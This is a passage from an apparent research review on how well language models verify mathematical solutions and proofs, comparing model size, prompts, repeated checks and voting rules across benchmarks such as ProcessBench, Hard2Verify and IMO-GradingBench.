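The shape of these curves is also uncertain because each is based on 15 models. Zhou and colleagues found that a flexible curve explained an additional 10% to 20% of the variation on hard and easy problems compared with a straight line. A flexible curve nearly always fits better than a line, and with 15 points some of that improvement could be noise. The curves also don't directly show the effect of model size, because the horizontal axis measures solving ability rather than parameter count. Qwen3-32B, for example, solves more problems than Qwen2.5-72B despite being less than half its size.

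The abilities to solve problems and to check proofs are less closely linked in newer models. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 11 recent models write proofs for 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams and judge 91 proofs of the same problems. A model got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it also explained what was wrong with the proof.

| Measure of checking | Rank correlation with proof-writing ability |
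|---|---|
| Flawed proofs rejected | 0.78 |
| Valid proofs accepted | −0.49 |
| F1 | 0.21 |
| Balanced accuracy (calculated from their results) | −0.16 |

With 11 models, only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. Models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting flawed ones, but some were too strict. GPT-5.5 wrote the most valid proofs but accepted only 53% of the valid proofs it judged. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of its 95 false rejections in the full set of 888 proofs to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious error. A score that combines the rates of false acceptance and false rejection can therefore stay the same while models get better at finding errors.

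### When solver and verifier grow together

As a verifier gets larger, its error rate can fall on a fixed set of solutions but rise in use. The following false acceptance rates are invented to illustrate this. Each large model has ten times as many parameters as the small one.

| | Small solver | Large solver |
|---|---|---|
| Small verifier | 32% | 64% |
| Large verifier | 20% | 40% |

The larger verifier accepts three eighths fewer wrong solutions, whichever solver produced them, so an experiment with a fixed solver would show a clear benefit from size. But replacing both the small solver and the small verifier with large ones would raise false acceptance from 32% to 40%.

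A formula that fits this table is

F = kS^b / V^a

where F is the false acceptance rate, S the solver's size, V the verifier's size and k a constant. Here a is about 0.20 and b about 0.30. If solver and verifier are the same size N, the formula becomes F = kN^(b − a), so false acceptance falls with size only if a is greater than b. Measuring a alone, as most comparisons of verifiers do, can't tell us which way it will go.

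Zhou and colleagues' results and Song and colleagues' smaller grid of solvers and verifiers both suggest that any scaling law for verification needs a term for the solver. Zhou and colleagues don't fit such a law to their data, and solver size would be a poor substitute for solver strength across model families.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats a verifier's false acceptance rate as varying between wrong solutions rather than fixed, and concludes that it has to be measured on the solver's own errors. A verifier may catch random errors very well but almost always miss the kind that a particular solver tends to make. By this reasoning, a good score on errors inserted by GPT-4o, as in PRMBench, or made by solvers from 2024, as in ProcessBench, is weak evidence of how often the verifier will miss a 2026 solver's errors.

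The problem is worst when developers use a verifier to train a solver, because the solver changes during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that a step scorer becomes less accurate during such training if developers don't update it. They suspect that error rates measured on fixed solutions understate how often a solver in training gets wrong answers accepted, but say nobody has measured this directly. A larger verifier may still be worth the extra compute here. In one experiment in their survey, the solver's best reward was 0.704 when it trained with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

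*Hard2Verify*, by contrast, suggests that verifiers may not need to be as strong as the solvers they check. When three frontier models checked their own solutions to hard open-ended problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. However, a verifier that accepts every step would already match the solver's share. If 70% of the steps are correct, it judges 70% of them correctly. A higher score shows that the verifier does better than accepting everything, but not that it catches most errors.

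### GPT-4o against a 7-billion-parameter verifier

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers of solutions by Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B. They used each verifier to filter a solver's 64 solutions to each problem, then measured how much accuracy rose among the solutions that remained. GPT-4o's advantage was largest on problems of medium difficulty with the two Llama solvers. It was smaller on very easy problems, on the hardest problems and with the strong Qwen solver.

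The small verifier did as well as GPT-4o mainly where neither improved accuracy much. On the easiest and hardest problems, each raised accuracy by 10 points or less. With Qwen2.5-72B as the solver, the gain peaked at about 10 points.

The small gain on easy problems is weak evidence about the verifiers, because the solver leaves little room for improvement. There is plenty of room on the hardest problems. If the solver is right 5% of the time and a verifier accepts half of the right solutions and 30% of the wrong ones, only 8% of the accepted solutions are right. Cutting false acceptance to 10% would raise that to 21%. A better verifier could therefore be very useful on hard problems, but GPT-4o wasn't enough of an improvement.

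Zhou and colleagues go further and conclude that model capacity is not the bottleneck. One pair of verifiers can't establish that, especially when the two also differ in pretraining and post-training. The larger verifier did not solve the problem, but a much stronger one might.

The same experiments suggest that using a smaller solver can sometimes save money. On 181 fairly easy problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap was 2.5 points, because the smaller model's errors were easier to catch. On the same problems, GPT-4o's filtering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 93.8% to 95.4%, about the same as the 95.2% GPT-4o achieved by solving them itself. Checking a solution took GPT-4o 193 tokens on average, compared with 482 for writing one.

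### Reasoning models and a larger verifier

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and answer without long reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models as verifiers with long reasoning switched on. Like the verifiers without long reasoning, these models rejected more correct solutions on hard problems and missed more errors by strong solvers, but they also caught more errors as problems became easier, which the other verifiers did not. Long reasoning may therefore help a verifier use its ability to solve a problem when it judges a solution, which Qwen2.5-72B failed to do when it judged GPT-4o's solution to the primes problem.

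The two main patterns also held in mathematics for Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model with more than three times as many total parameters as the largest open verifier in the main experiment. But it uses only 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than Qwen2.5-72B or Qwen3-32B, so it is a weaker test of scale than its total parameter count suggests. Qwen2.5-72B still showed both patterns when prompted to check step by step or to solve the problem before judging the solution.

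These checks changed the verifier but kept the original 15 solvers, none of which reasoned at length. So the checks don't show how well a reasoning verifier catches the errors of a reasoning solver, which may already have corrected its more obvious mistakes.

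## Small and frontier models as checkers of mathematical proofs

Many proofs have no final answer to check, so a verifier has to judge the argument itself. Naik and colleagues concluded that this doesn't require a frontier model. The smaller models they tested came within about 10 points of the frontier models in balanced accuracy, and some caught up when they judged each proof twelve times with a mix of prompts. The result is useful to anyone paying for verification, but it shows less about the effect of model size than it seems to.

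### Six models and three prompts

The proofs came from three collections, IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench. Each contains olympiad-level problems with several model-written proofs that human experts graded. The verifiers received only the problem and the proof, without a reference solution or marking scheme.

The frontier models were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at low and high reasoning effort. The smaller models were all open and included GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion. "Small" is relative, since two of these four are larger than any open verifier in the main experiments by Lu and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues.

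Naik and colleagues took one prompt from the work behind each collection. The IMOBench prompt gives little guidance, the GIMO prompt requires a strict check of every step, and the ProofBench7pt prompt uses a grading rubric. Each model judged every proof three times with each prompt. Self-consistency is the share of proofs that received the same verdict all three times.

This measure is demanding because a verifier that is usually right about a proof can still look unreliable. If a verifier accepts a particular proof with probability q, the chance of three identical verdicts is q³ + (1 − q)³, which is only 73% at q = 90%.

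### Accuracy, consistency and the choice of prompt

Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. The gap in self-consistency was larger, up to about 25 points. Even the most consistent open model, Qwen3.5-122B, was 7.6 points behind the least consistent frontier model.

Nearly all of the accuracy gap came from flawed proofs. On average, the open models' false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher than the frontier models', while the false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. The open models were therefore worse at telling sound proofs from flawed ones, since greater leniency alone would also have made them reject clearly fewer sound proofs.

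The prompt mattered more than the model. The strict GIMO prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27.3 points, more than twice the difference between the best and worst models. Its two error rates together therefore rose by almost 55 points. For most models the prompt brought false acceptance close to zero, so the lost accuracy came from rejecting sound proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a verifier working step by step can miss how the whole proof resolves an apparent gap.

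The reported gap between open and frontier models therefore depends on which prompts are averaged. If GPT-5.2 did equally well with the other two prompts, leaving out the GIMO prompt would raise its average by about 9 points, nearly the whole range between models.

### Two ways to pass a flawed proof

Naik and colleagues read the explanations that open models gave for accepting flawed proofs and found two common failures. Sometimes the verifier repeated the faulty step and declared it valid. In one case it accepted an invalid combination of inequalities. An invented example of such an error is inferring a − c < b − d from a < b and c < d. If a = 1, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 5, both premises are true, but the conclusion becomes 1 < −3, which is false.

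In other cases the verifier repaired the proof without mentioning the repair. For example, if a proof covers only even numbers, the verifier might work out the odd case itself, find that the theorem is true and accept the incomplete proof.

To find out whether the models could detect such errors at all, Naik and colleagues had a coding agent, Claude Code, search for better prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. The agent used 140 flawed proofs from IMO-GradingBench, in which GPT-5 Mini had labelled the errors with the help of the correct proof and the grading rubric. The search produced twelve prompts. One makes use of the second failure by having the model try to repair the proof and reject it if it needs repairs.

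GPT-OSS-120B found the labelled error in 137 of the 140 flawed proofs, counting a proof if at least one prompt succeeded. With the same prompts, GPT-OSS-20B reported errors in 137 proofs and Qwen3.5-35B in 90. About 85% of these errors matched the labels, or roughly 117 for GPT-OSS-20B and 76 for Qwen3.5-35B.

Naik and colleagues conclude that small models already have most of the mathematical ability they need but that ordinary prompts fail to bring it out. Experiments in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) give this some support. GPT-OSS-120B had an AUC of 68% when it judged whole research-level proofs and 90% when it judged whether one specific proposed error was real and serious. The figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different sets of judgments, but they suggest that the model can often assess an error that it would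 not have found.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, similarly found that in formal logic, models often wrote proofs containing faulty inferences that they rejected when they saw them in isolation.

The result of 137 out of 140 is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the search optimized the prompts on those same proofs. Some of the wording seems to reflect particular errors in them. For example, one prompt contains a warning about false claims about the pieces left after removing an edge from a star-shaped graph. The result for Qwen3.5-35B, which the search did not use, is much less impressive.

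Finding an error with at least one of twelve prompts is also much easier than verifying a proof. If each prompt independently rejected 10% of sound proofs, 72% of them would be rejected by at least one prompt. Some of the prompts had higher false rejection rates, up to 37.3%.

### Twelve calls against one

A usable verifier must also accept sound proofs, so Naik and colleagues ran a second search for high balanced accuracy. The resulting ensemble calls the same model twelve times. Five calls use a general grading prompt, and seven use specialized prompts that ask the model to check, for example, whether the conditions of each theorem hold. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it.

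On ProofBench, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than both frontier models, and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The other open models also improved, although Naik and colleagues had tuned the ensemble only on GPT-OSS-120B.

A vote helps most when the calls err independently. Suppose each call accepts 90% of sound proofs and 40% of flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. If the calls err independently and a proof passes when at least eight of twelve accept it, the vote accepts 99.6% of sound proofs and 5.7% of flawed ones. Its balanced accuracy is 97%, a gain of 22 points. The actual gain for Qwen3.5-35B was about 10 points, so many of its errors must recur from call to call.

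Naik and colleagues also ran the best single prompt twelve times and chose the most favourable threshold afterwards, but this did worse on both measures than the ensemble of different prompts. If twelve identical calls each accept a proof with a probability of two thirds, they produce eight votes to accept on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so the verdict often changes from one run to the next. If eight different prompts nearly always accept the proof and four nearly always reject it, the average is the same but the count hardly changes.

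Each verdict in the frontier models' scores came from one call with a general prompt, rather than twelve calls. Voting can improve strong verifiers too. Nie and colleagues compared single calls with votes over 16 calls on the difficult problems of *Hard2Verify*, keeping the false rejection rate at or below 5%. Voting raised the share of flawed solutions rejected from 54.4% to 69.2% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 66.3% to 82.9% for the stronger GPT-5 mini.

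Averaging also helps when the model gives graded scores. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), averaging five scores per proof from Nvidia's Nemotron raised the correlation with human grades on 90 proofs from 0.56 for a single score to 0.73.

Frontier models might gain less from voting than open ones because they are already more consistent. A verifier that always repeats its verdict gains nothing from repeated calls with the same prompt. The gap might therefore narrow even in a fair comparison, but we can't tell from Naik and colleagues' results by how much.

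The tuning also favours the ensemble on one of the collections. The search used 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench (the 140 flawed ones above and 60 sound ones), and Naik and colleagues report results on all 1,000 proofs in that collection, including those 200. With the ensemble, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of the flawed proofs there and rejected 14% of the sound ones. GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted only 5% of the flawed proofs with a single call, so someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting flawed proofs would still have reason to choose it.

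A developer choosing the cheapest adequate verifier can reasonably compare twelve calls to a small model with one call to an expensive model. But this comparison can't measure the effect of model size, because the number of calls and the prompts also differ.

No one outside OpenAI and Google knows how large GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are. Naik and colleagues compared them as products, so their results can't be used to estimate a slope or exponent for size. The open families allow a cleaner comparison, but with only two sizes each. The two GPT-OSS models are a weak test of scale because they have nearly the same number of active parameters.

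### University-level proofs

Frontier models were less clearly ahead on more advanced mathematics. Kong and colleagues gave eleven models 888 proofs for problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. Experts marked the first fatal error in each flawed proof, as well as errors that a minor correction would fix.

One problem is to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves that enclose a given area. The proof shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but it doesn't show that a shortest curve exists. The experts marked this gap as fatal. The same proof contains a sign error in the direction of a vector, which they marked as fixable.

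The table gives the error rates of ten of the models, with balanced accuracy calculated from them.

| Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7% | 21.1% | 76.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.8% | 8.5% | 73.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.9% | 19.2% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 71.5% |
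| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.3% | 4.8% | 67.0% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 61.3% | 4.8% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 66.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model, accepted flawed proofs about as often as GPT-OSS-120B and a model with 35 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 had slightly lower balanced accuracy than GPT-OSS-120B, even though it is clearly better at writing proofs. These results fit Naik and colleagues' claim that frontier models have no large advantage in verification, but not their more optimistic view that small models are good enough, since a verifier that accepts 61% of flawed proofs is of little use on its own.

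The prompt may explain some of GPT-5.2's poor result. Kong and colleagues asked the verifier to find the first faulty step and to judge poorly justified steps conservatively. Their prompt resembles the GIMO prompt that lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy so much in the other study. They used only this prompt, so we can't tell how much the ranking would change with another.

The benchmark's design also raises the error rates. A proof counts as fully correct only if it has no errors, so a verifier that overlooks a sign error can misjudge a proof whose argument holds. Kong and colleagues removed easily judged proofs and kept those on which repeated verdicts by Intern-S2-Preview-35B disagreed. This makes the test harder than ordinary use, probably most of all for that model. The identical figures for Intern-S2-Preview-35B and GPT-OSS-120B may be a copying error, although the two also score almost the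 same when their explanations count toward the score.

Models sometimes rejected flawed proofs without giving a correct reason. Kong and colleagues gave full credit for identifying all the relevant errors and half credit for rejecting the proof but missing the main error. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of flawed proofs but earned only 55.1% of the possible credit.

They then trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B as a verifier, using about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. The reward depended on the explanation as well as the verdict. On 94 held-out proofs, a single pass had a balanced accuracy of 79.2%, compared with 63.9% before training and 71.6% for GPT-5.5. Running eight passes and accepting a proof only if all of them accepted it raised balanced accuracy to 82.2%.

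Unlike the results with Naik and colleagues' ensemble, this lead doesn't depend on extra calls. But the training proofs address the benchmark's own problems, so the verifier may have learned facts about those problems that GPT-5.5 had to work out. Kong and colleagues also give the trained verifier a reference solution when they use it to grade new proofs. If it had one in this comparison and GPT-5.5 didn't, that would explain part of the lead. With 94 proofs, each balanced accuracy also has a standard error of about four points.

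### Grading olympiad proofs from 0 to 7

A verifier can also assign partial marks. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as graders, with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. The models graded 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, made by planting errors in correct solutions. Human experts had graded the same solutions from 0 to 7.

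Their main measure, quadratic weighted kappa, compares the grader's squared errors with those expected if its grades had no relation to the experts':

kappa = 1 − observed squared disagreement / squared disagreement expected by chance

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A four-mark disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-mark disagreement. The two human annotators' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the marking scheme, and the best score without it was 0.53.

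The table shows averages for single attempts at grading.

| Grader | With marking scheme | Without |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.59 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 0.31 | – |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Larger models were not clearly better here. Qwen3.5 did no better with 27 billion parameters than with 9 billion, and DeepSeek's Flash model slightly outscored the larger Pro. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini when given the marking scheme, but not without it. These comparisons rest on 48 solutions to six problems, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Switching long reasoning on or off made a much larger difference, from 0.23 to 0.63 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

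Some of the smaller models scored lower when given the reference solution and marking scheme. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.45 to 0.29. Ospanov and colleagues examined similar drops in GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B and found that these models often failed to follow the reference solution and made up parts of their analysis. With the marking scheme, most models also gave too many marks, with an average excess of about 1.9 for Qwen3.5-27B and 1.0 for GPT-5.

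Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned the two Qwen3.5 models on 200 solutions with errors inserted by Claude Opus 4.6. The Qwen models graded without long reasoning in this experiment, so their scores before fine-tuning differ from those above.

| Qwen3.5 model | With marking scheme, before | With marking scheme, after | Without, before | Without, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
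| 27 billion | 0.36 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |

With the marking scheme, fine-tuning both models narrowed the gap between them from 0.34 to 0.12 and brought the smaller one level with the untrained larger one. Their typical errors became almost identical, at about 2.1 marks. Without the marking scheme, both stayed near chance, so the training probably taught them to apply a scheme more than to find errors without one. The training data also included other flawed solutions to the same six olympiad problems, and the team updated all the parameters of the smaller model but only a small added set in the larger one, so this isn't a clean test of size.

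The same study comes closer to the comparison missing from Naik and colleagues' work because it used a better grading procedure with both small and frontier models. In this procedure, MABGrader, a model writes an argument for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair the arguments are, focusing on the most promising grades.

Compared with a majority vote over 16 attempts, MABGrader raised Qwen3.5-27B from 0.30 to 0.57 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.45 to 0.63. The small model with MABGrader therefore beat the frontier model with majority voting. When both used MABGrader, the frontier model still led, but by 0.06 instead of 0.15. If the same holds for pass-or-fail verdicts, Naik and colleagues' ensemble would narrow the gap without closing it. MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so these results don't show how well a verifier would do without them.

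### Evidence from the second half of 2026

No published study appears to report false acceptance and rejection rates on human-graded proofs for the strongest models of autumn 2026. There are only individual cases, mostly of errors the models missed.

At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a system built on Nemotron scored 30 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that official graders gave its proofs full marks on four problems but only one mark each on Problems 3 and 6. Both of the team's model-based evaluations had credited those two proofs. A system that searches until its verifier accepts a proof will tend to find flawed proofs that the verifier misjudges, especially on problems where sound proofs are rare.

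Nie and colleagues report that their system, OSVerify, found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a long-open problem in number theory. Human readers had missed the mistake, as had twelve rounds of review with two newer frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. OSVerify uses one set of model calls to propose possible errors and another to check each of them, and here it also ran on frontier models. Its success may therefore be due more to how it searched for errors than to model size.

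OSVerify also found real mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed in all eleven OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. A grader who passes only perfect proofs would have failed all eleven, but their main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected, so whether accepting these papers was an error depends on the grading standard.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, reports a more favourable result. It accepts a proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 calls accept it. One of its authors reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct, but a sample this small is still compatible with about a quarter of accepted proofs being flawed. The review also doesn't show how many flawed proofs the calls would accept from a weaker solver.

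Some developers already use a cheap verifier and make its task easier. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) calls Gemini 3.1 Flash four times, gives it the known correct proof for comparison, and requires at least three of the calls to accept. Supplying a correct proof is practical for a benchmark but impossible for a new theorem, because no such proof is known yet.

### Machine-checked proofs

When a proof is written in a formal language, a language model doesn't have to judge its individual steps. In Lean, the formal proof language most widely used in AI work, a proof is code, and a small conventional program checks that every step follows from the rules. The reliability of that check doesn't depend on the size of the model that wrote the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system called AxiomProver, which translates an ordinary problem statement into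 Lean and develops a proof that a separate checker then verifies.

Lean can't determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, OpenAI released a Lean version of its 2026 proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, it establishes statements C and D of the official prize problem. Those statements allow an outside force to act on the fluid, so they don't settle what happens without one. A reader has to compare the formal statement with the intended question to notice this. In *Magenta* (2026), a language model makes this kind of comparison after Lean has accepted a proof. It checks the formal statement and proof against the original problem and informal solution, and rejects the proof if they don't match.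 The language model's false acceptance rate therefore still matters, but for errors in the translation rather than errors in the proof's steps.

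## Longer checking in place of a larger model

Developers who can't afford a large verifier can have a small one reason for longer or check the same solution several times. In some experiments, this raised accuracy more than using a model with ten times as many parameters did. The gain depends on how the developer combines the verdicts, and a small verifier that becomes more accurate than a large one this way can also cost more to run.

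### Verifiers that write out their checks

A step scorer reads a solution only once, so it spends no more computation on a hard step than on an easy one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, trained verifiers that write out a check of each step before scoring it. The verifier analyses the step in words, writes a short Python program to test it and receives the program's output. It then judges whether the step is correct, and the probability it gives to "Yes" is the step's score. The written checks vary between attempts, so a developer can average the scores from several, which wouldn't help with a step scorer because it gives the same score each time.

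In one example, a solution replaced cos 86° with sin 2°. The verifier's written analysis accepted this, but its program computed different values for the two (about 0.070 and 0.035). After some confused reasoning, the verifier derived cos 86° = sin(90° − 86°) = sin 4° and rejected the step.

Zhao and colleagues trained verifiers on 23,000 solutions to MATH problems, using checks written by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They labeled steps using repeated completions, as in Math-Shepherd, but counted a step as good only if the chance of reaching the right answer after it was at least 80% of the chance before it. If a model finishes correctly 60% of the time before a step and 30% after it, the step is bad under this rule but would probably be good under Math-Shepherd's. They then discarded every solution on which these labels and QwQ-32B's verdicts disagreed, about half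 of the total.

The table shows F1 on ProcessBench, where a verifier must locate the first wrong step. The last two rows show the step scorers that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels.

| Verifier | Parameters | Training solutions | One check | Eight checks, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM | 1.5 billion | 23,000 | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM | 7 billion | 23,000 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM | 32 billion | 23,000 | 77.6 | 82.6 |
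| Same data, no written check | 7 billion | 23,000 | 60.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7 billion | about 344,000 | 73.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72 billion | about 344,000 | 78.3 | – |

The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM outscores the 72-billion-parameter step scorer only with repeated sampling. With a single check, it scores lower on all four problem sets, but with eight it scores higher on all except GSM8K. On those three sets, it both locates more errors and accepts more sound solutions.

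Most of the benefit comes from the written reasoning. At 7 billion parameters, writing out one check added 15.2 points over answering immediately. Code added much less. A version that Zhao and colleagues trained without code scored 78.8 with eight checks, compared with 80.5 for the full version.

Repeated checking made up for a difference in size only among the larger models. Eight checks by the 7-billion-parameter verifier beat one check by the 32-billion-parameter verifier. But the smallest verifier, even with eight checks, scored almost 12 points lower than the 7-billion-parameter verifier did with one.

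Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters added little to the verifiers' accuracy, which Zhao and colleagues take as a reason to prefer the smaller model. Two other factors could have kept the gain small. All three verifiers learned to imitate a 32-billion-parameter teacher, so the largest had less to gain from it. The two smaller verifiers also derive from Qwen2.5-Math, while the largest derives from the general Qwen2.5 model.

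### A thousand training examples and no clear trend with size

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes ThinkPRM, a similar verifier that needed even less training data. It reasons in words but doesn't run code. An earlier version of QwQ-32B wrote checks of solutions from PRM800K, and Khalifa and colleagues kept 1,000 in which every verdict matched the human label. These checks cover about 8,000 labelled steps, roughly 1% of the dataset. The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM outperformed a step scorer that the researchers trained from the same starting model on all 712,000 labels.

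The next table gives F1 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench. These scores are for a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, so they aren't comparable with GenPRM's.

| Starting model | F1, prompted only | Unusable replies | F1, after training | Unusable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.0 | 51.4% | 76.3 | 1.4% |
| 7 billion | 44.8 | 18.2% | 73.4 | 1.1% |
| 14 billion | 72.8 | 13.3% | 87.3 | 2.3% |
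| 32 billion | 50.6 | 7.9% | 73.1 | 15.1% |

Before training, the prompted models' scores rose steeply with size between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Part of that rise came from replies that repeated themselves, never finished or gave no verdict in the required form. After training, the smallest verifier scored higher than those with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The largest started from a different reasoning model, and Khalifa and colleagues found it hard to train with their method, which updated only a small added set of parameters. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that size doesn't help. The rise before training is equally weak evidence of a benefit from size, because training on 1,000 examples was enough to remove it.

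### Human labels on frontier mathematics

The models that wrote ProcessBench's solutions date from 2024. *Hard2Verify* uses solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, most of which require proofs. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it contained an error or depended on an earlier error.

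The table shows results for some of the 29 verifiers. F1 combines the two rates as it does on ProcessBench. The reasoning models ran at their highest effort.

| Verifier | Parameters | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 84.4% | 13.2% | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 88.3% | 32.6% | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 96.8% | 15.3% | 26.4 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 93.0% | 37.6% | 53.5 |
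| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 94.2% | 36.8% | 52.9 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 91.9% | 36.0% | 51.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 93.1% | 57.3% | 70.9 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7 billion | 87.1% | 28.0% | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72 billion | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 |
| GPT-5 | not published | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 |

Model size makes little consistent difference here. The three Qwen3 models are practically tied despite a fourfold range in size, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model catches fewer than half as many wrong steps as the 14-billion-parameter one. The larger step scorer beat the smaller one on ProcessBench but does worse here. Almost all the verifiers accept most sound steps, so the strong ones are those that catch more wrong steps.

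Reasoning effort made a much larger difference than model size. Going from low to high effort raised F1 from 59.7 to 70.9 for the smaller GPT-OSS model and from 61.5 to 74.6 for the larger one. *Hard2Verify* also tested whether many short checks could produce the same gain. Taking a majority vote on each step across 4 to 16 low-effort checks by the smaller model hardly changed the score. The paper's explanation is that checking a solution is sequential, so spending more time on each step helps more than making several rushed judgments.

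That explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. GenPRM's eight checks also ran in parallel, and averaging them helped at every model size. Khalifa and colleagues compared running checks in parallel with repeatedly asking the same verifier to reconsider its verdict. At equal token budgets, the two methods picked answers to MATH problems about equally well, though parallel checks did slightly better in some cases.

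Majority voting favours the verdict the verifier gives most often. If checks err independently, a majority of nine catches an error 90% of the time when a single check catches it 70% of the time, but only 10% of the time when a single check catches it 30% of the time. With one check, GenPRM's 7-billion-parameter verifier located the error in about two thirds or more of flawed solutions, so voting could raise that rate. On solutions from frontier models, a low-effort check probably misses many of the errors more often than not. Voting would make those errors even less likely to be caught, though it would still help with the easier ones.

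### One objection is enough

Rejecting a proof if any check finds an error can catch flaws that most checks miss. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. The invented example below compares it with a majority vote for a verifier that catches 30% of flawed proofs and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, again with independent errors.

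| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 70% | 5% | 62.5% |
| Majority of nine | 90% | almost 0% | 55% |
| Reject if any of nine objects | 4% | 37% | 79.5% |

Huang and colleagues found the same contrast on human-graded olympiad proofs. Performance rose steadily with the number of checks when one objection was enough to reject a proof, but barely changed under majority voting.

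The most efficient version first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With three rounds, it makes at most seven checks. On the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, this cut GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate from about 34% to 18% but raised its false rejection rate from 8% to 15%. It also improved GPT-5-mini more than using the same number of tokens for longer reasoning in a single check. *Hard2Verify* found the opposite with short checks.

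The rule is safe only if the verifier rarely reports errors that aren't there. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the rejections that were false according to the human grades. Of the 20 from GPT-5-mini, 10 pointed to a critical error that the graders had missed, 6 to a minor flaw and 4 to nothing real. Of the 20 from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, 18 had no basis. Running more checks with the weaker verifier therefore produces more unfounded objections, which this rule cannot correct.

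Other thresholds lie between the two extremes. The twelve-call ensemble that Naik and colleagues built, for instance, rejects a proof when five calls object.

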